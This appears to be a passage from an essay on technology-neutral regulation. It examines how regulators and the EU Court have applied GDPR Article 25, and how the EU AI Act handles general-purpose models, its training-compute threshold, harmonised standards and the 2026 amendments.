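### What regulators and the Court have made of it

Regulators began applying the article soon after it took effect. *Unlocking Data Protection By Design & By Default* (May 2023), from the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, draws on more than 92 regulatory cases, court rulings and guidelines. They came from 16 European Economic Area countries, the United Kingdom and the European Data Protection Board, and covered technologies ranging from school software to AI systems that try to recognise customers' emotions.

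In 2019 the Romanian regulator fined UniCredit Bank €130,000 because its payment documents showed the payer's address or national identification number to the recipient of a transfer. More than 337,000 people were affected. The system was working as built, and nobody had broken into it.

The largest fines have come from Ireland, where many technology companies have their European headquarters. In November 2022 the Irish Data Protection Commission fined Meta €265 million over tools for finding contacts on Facebook and Instagram. Outsiders had used the tools to match phone numbers to profiles in bulk, and a dataset covering some 533 million Facebook users later appeared online. The Commission based the decision on Article 25 alone, which is the best evidence against the charge that the article is redundant. In September 2023 it fined TikTok €345 million for several breaches, including a breach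 of Article 25 for making the accounts of users under 18 public by default.

A December 2024 decision imposed separate fines for breaching two paragraphs of Article 25. A Facebook video feature, in combination with two other features, had issued digital keys that gave full access to other people's accounts, and attackers used them on about 29 million accounts worldwide. Of the €251 million total, €130 million was for failing to build data protection principles into the design and €110 million was for failing to protect data by default.

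These fines weaken Bygrave's prediction that regulators would find it hard to impose stiff sanctions under such general wording, but they do less to weaken his point about incentives. Meta's turnover in 2023 was about $135 billion, so a 2% cap would have allowed a fine of roughly $2.7 billion, some ten times what it paid. All of the Irish decisions also came years after the faults. Other companies can learn from each decision fairly precisely what not to build, as they could have from a technology-specific rule, but the decisions came too late to help the people whose data had leaked.

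The EU Court of Justice has since relied on Article 25, among other provisions, to impose duties that apply before any harm occurs. In *Russmedia* (C-492/23), decided in December 2025, someone had placed an advertisement on a Romanian online marketplace that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services, with her photographs and phone number. The marketplace removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it. The Court held that the operator was a controller of the personal data in the advertisement. It required such operators to identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them and to check whether the advertiser is the person described. If the advertiser is someone else, the operator must refuse publication unless the person described has explicitly consented or another exception applies.

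This is a specific design requirement for one kind of service, derived from a text that mentions neither marketplaces nor advertisements. It compensates for a weakness, since removal within an hour was no remedy once copies existed. It is harder on innovation, because a small classifieds site now needs some way to screen what its users submit and to verify who they are. Checking identities to protect personal data also means collecting more of it.

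## What the three aims imply for AI law

Hildebrandt and Tielemans published their article eight years before the European Commission proposed a general law on artificial intelligence, so mainly later writers have applied it to AI law. Ojanen (2025), in *Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation*, asks whether neutrality will help the EU's AI Act keep up with technology, and cites the 2013 article for the point that neutral law may sometimes need technology-specific legislation to reach its goals. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, is a useful test because its drafters aimed for neutrality but made an exception while drafting it.

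### From intended uses to general-purpose models

In its April 2021 proposal, the Commission wrote that the definition of AI should be "as technology neutral and future proof as possible". The definition it proposed was less neutral, because it covered software developed with techniques from a list (machine learning, logic-based methods and statistical methods), which the Commission could update. The final Act drops the list and defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, treat this as a good example of functional drafting. The definition applies whether the ability to infer comes from hand-written logic, labelled examples or trial and error.

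Most duties then depend on what a system is for. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" uses in areas such as education, law enforcement and migration. Software that marks exams is high-risk whatever technique its developer used.

This scheme assumed that every AI system has an intended purpose that its provider knows when putting it on the market. That assumption failed when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while legislators were still working on the proposal. The model behind ChatGPT could draft a contract or write code, and other companies could build it into their own products. The 2021 draft covered a wide range of techniques, but its categories suited AI that did one job.

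Meyers and colleagues explain why legislators did not just classify each product by its use. Companies building on the models said they could not take responsibility for faults inside them, nor could the models' developers, they said, for uses they did not control. Some legislators also thought that certain risks came from the models themselves. Legislators therefore added separate rules for general-purpose AI models to the Act. Providers of these models must supply technical documentation and a summary of the training data, and comply with copyright law. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate and adversarially test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

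The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as a multiplication). Engineers estimate the total by multiplying the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) by the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data, and then by six. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold, while training it on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁵, which exceeds it.

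France, Germany and Italy argued in a joint paper in November 2023 that the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such", and that two tiers of rules for models would violate its neutrality. They were right if neutrality means ignoring how a product works. Under Hildebrandt's definition, a law is neutral if people keep their protection when a new technology arrives, and the 2021 draft did badly on that. It would have placed few duties on the developer of a model with no declared purpose, and made the company that adapted the model responsible for something it could not inspect.

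### Did the exception make the Act more durable?

Ojanen examined nine policy documents that mention neutrality or future-proofing, including the final Act, the Commission's proposal, and papers from governments, industry and civil society. Ojanen analysed how much the law covers, how well it anticipates risks, and whether its enforcement will last.

The model rules matter most for coverage. Ojanen argues that the Act would have been severely outdated without them, so departing from neutrality made it more future-proof. Ojanen concludes that legislators should ask whether a provision widens or narrows the law's reach as technology develops, and worry less about whether it is neutral.

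Neutral drafting was less successful at anticipating risks. Providers of high-risk systems must address "reasonably foreseeable" risks, and the Act relies heavily on monitoring after release. The Commission can add new high-risk uses, but only within the areas already listed. On enforcement, Ojanen finds that the Commission's powers to amend the Act should help it last while somewhat reducing parliamentary control, and suggests Ohm's sunset clauses as a possible remedy.

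In the documents, people also use the same words for different aims. Industry groups mostly wanted neutrality to leave room for innovation, whereas civil society groups wanted a law that would keep protecting fundamental rights. Hildebrandt and Tielemans had distinguished these aims in 2013.

Nine documents can show how people argued about the Act, but not how durable it will be, and Ojanen acknowledges that its durability is so far only potential. The evidence that specific rules helped comes largely from one episode, which can be read another way. The Act defines a general-purpose AI model by function, as one that displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. That definition closed most of the gap without naming a technique. The one plainly technology-specific part is the compute threshold, so the AI Act strongly supports the 2013 thesis only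 if the threshold was also needed.

### The compute threshold judged by each aim

A provider whose model crosses the training-compute threshold must notify the Commission. It may argue that the model lacks the capabilities that would make it a systemic risk, but under the Act this argument should succeed only "exceptionally". The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Supporters of the threshold point out that more training compute has generally meant more capable models, that developers can measure compute early, and that outsiders can verify it. Applying the three objectives of 2013 reveals different faults in the threshold, though Ojanen does not judge it by them.

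The threshold fits Hildebrandt and Tielemans's compensation aim less well than the cookie rule does. It singles out one way of building AI and adds protection, but computation does not in itself harm anyone. The cookie rule regulates the intrusion directly, while the threshold is a guess about which models could do harm. "Systemic risk" also covers much more than human rights.

The guess can be wrong when a developer uses a large model to train a small one, a process called distillation. The small model can then perform nearly as well on many tasks. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 7 × 10²³ operations for its own training, or 7% of the threshold, yet it may inherit many of the large model's risks. The Commission's guidelines treat the small model as part of the original if the same provider made it, but not if another company did. Meyers and colleagues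 add that the Act doesn't require providers of models below the threshold to report serious incidents, even if someone dies.

The innovation objective is harder to apply. Two models with the same abilities can face different duties because one developer found a more efficient way to train. Rewarding efficiency may be reasonable, but this still discriminates between designs, and companies may spend effort on staying under the threshold instead of on safety. Meyers and colleagues warn that the Act may lock in one technology and one business model, in which one company develops a model, a second builds a system on it and a third uses the system. In practice, companies combine several models and build on each other's outputs.

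On the other hand, the industry had asked for a measurable test, which lets a company work out before it starts training which rules will apply. With a test of "high-impact capabilities" alone, it could not be sure. Amazon and Microsoft, which both have an interest in lighter rules for models, were among the supporters of the CERRE paper. But the paper also points out that the Act barely covers the platforms on which they and others host models, which does not obviously serve their interests.

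A fixed number is a weak choice for sustainability. The legislators knew this, so they gave the Commission power to change the threshold by delegated act. The Commission had sought a similar power over data protection by design but did not get it. A change to the threshold takes effect only if neither the Parliament nor the Council objects within three months, which either can extend by another three. This technical detail can therefore be updated without the slow procedure that prevented reform of the cookie rule.

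Making the compute threshold easy to amend solves only part of the problem. The threshold can become too low as cheaper computing brings more ordinary models above it, or too high as better training methods let developers reach a given ability with less compute. The Act also describes high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so a model may drop out of the top group while remaining as dangerous as it was on release, unless defences have improved.

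Meyers and colleagues suggest counting users instead. That test is technology-neutral, simple to apply and hard to game, and it reflects the number of people exposed. But nobody knows how many users a model will have until after its release, and a single user might be able to attack a hospital's network with it. Meyers and colleagues also expect the threshold to matter less as the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, learns to assess capabilities directly. This seems the most likely outcome, and the threshold would then have served mainly to get enforcement started.

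New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A revenue threshold is neutral between technologies and spares small companies, but it doesn't measure what a model can do. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 defined a frontier model by training compute, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and separately covered some models distilled from one above that threshold.

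### Neutrality as an argument for a narrower Act

In *The AI Act Should Be Technology Neutral*, written for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Grady (2023) argued that the Act's broad definition of AI penalised technologies that posed no novel risk. Grady wanted the Act to cover only the approaches that create significant challenges, chiefly machine learning systems that people cannot interpret. The accompanying press release, ITIF's *AI Act Should Be Tech Neutral to Avoid Slowing Innovation* (2023), called for equal treatment of processes that use AI and those that do not.

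Ojanen replies that a definition limited to uninterpretable machine learning would itself be technology-specific. Ojanen and Grady are comparing different things. If one bank decides on loans with a simple formula and another uses a transparent rule-based AI system, Grady sees no reason to burden the second bank more than the first. Ojanen compares different kinds of AI and sees the definition singling out one of them.

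If the danger to a loan applicant is that nobody can explain a refusal, the compensation objective calls for a rule about opaque systems. Grady would then have reached the 2013 conclusion from the opposite political direction, since treating technologies equally would require a special rule for one of them. But a transparent points system can also discriminate, and supporters of the broad definition feared that a narrow one would leave out many systems that threaten fundamental rights.

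### Who fills in the detail

In *Technology neutrality in European Union digital regulation*, Almada applies the idea of neutrality as delegation to the AI Act. This raises practical questions about who exercises the delegated power, what safeguards bind them and whether the delegation serves the regulator's aims.

For high-risk systems, CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, hold much of the power. The Act sets requirements such as human oversight and appropriate accuracy, and the two organisations' standards are supposed to turn these into something an engineer can test. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has officially published for this purpose, is presumed to comply with the corresponding requirements.

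According to the article *Standardised bias?*, this approach is attractive because legislators can keep the law general and neutral and leave the detail to "more agile" bodies. These bodies have not been agile so far. The European Parliament research service's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), records that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and that the organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025. CEN and CENELEC (2025) then adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures to speed up the work. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026.

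Ojanen is more troubled by the lack of public control. Deciding how much error or bias to tolerate in a system that screens migrants is a political choice, even when it appears in a technical document. Hildebrandt requires democratic participation in legal protection by design, and a committee of industry experts is a poor substitute. The European Ombudsman has also received a complaint about the transparency of the process, and the case file includes questions about the range of experts on the committee.

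As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose AI models and was pointing companies to a voluntary code of practice, which the AI Office had developed with nearly 1,000 stakeholders. Ojanen thinks the code anticipates risks better than the Act's article on risk management. But following the code does not give a company the presumption of conformity that following a harmonised standard would.

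### The 2026 amendments

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026. Rules for the listed uses will now apply from December 2027, and rules for AI in regulated products from August 2028. The recitals give the late standards as one reason. Delegation was supposed to help neutral law keep pace with technology, but here it left people without the law's main protections for at least another 16 months.

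Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the amendments from the other side, calling them "more cosmetic than real". Raposo argues that the Act requires too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only given itself more time.

One amendment does add protection. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems made for this purpose. It also covers any system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material without significant technical modification, if the provider has not put reasonable safeguards in place. A recital links whether safeguards are adequate to the state of the art, as Article 25 of the GDPR does for data protection.

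The rule on "nudification" apps is probably the clearest case of compensation in the Act. Legislators wrote it because they saw that these apps were harming people, women in particular, and that the original list of banned practices did not expressly cover them. Although the rule was written for a specific threat, it describes what a system does and names no model type or training method, so it should still apply if the technique changes. It supports the case for specific legislation, and also the view that such legislation can usually describe a function.

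The Omnibus names technologies in a new annex, which sorts AI systems into symbolic AI, several kinds of machine learning, generative AI and "emerging" technologies. The annex identifies which kinds of system an outside assessment body is competent to inspect, because the people checking compliance need to know the technology even where the requirements are neutral. A body that knows expert systems, for example, may be unable to test an image classifier. The annex imposes no duties on the systems' developers, and the Commission can update the list by delegated act.

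The annex lists agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and act with little supervision, among the emerging technologies. Meyers and colleagues doubt that agents fit the Act's main categories. The same agent might book travel and screen job applicants, and its provider may not know in advance which tasks it will take on. The assumption that a system has a single intended purpose, which ChatGPT undermined in 2022, is also a problem for agents. A compute threshold for the underlying model does little to solve this, because much of the risk depends on how people deploy the agent.
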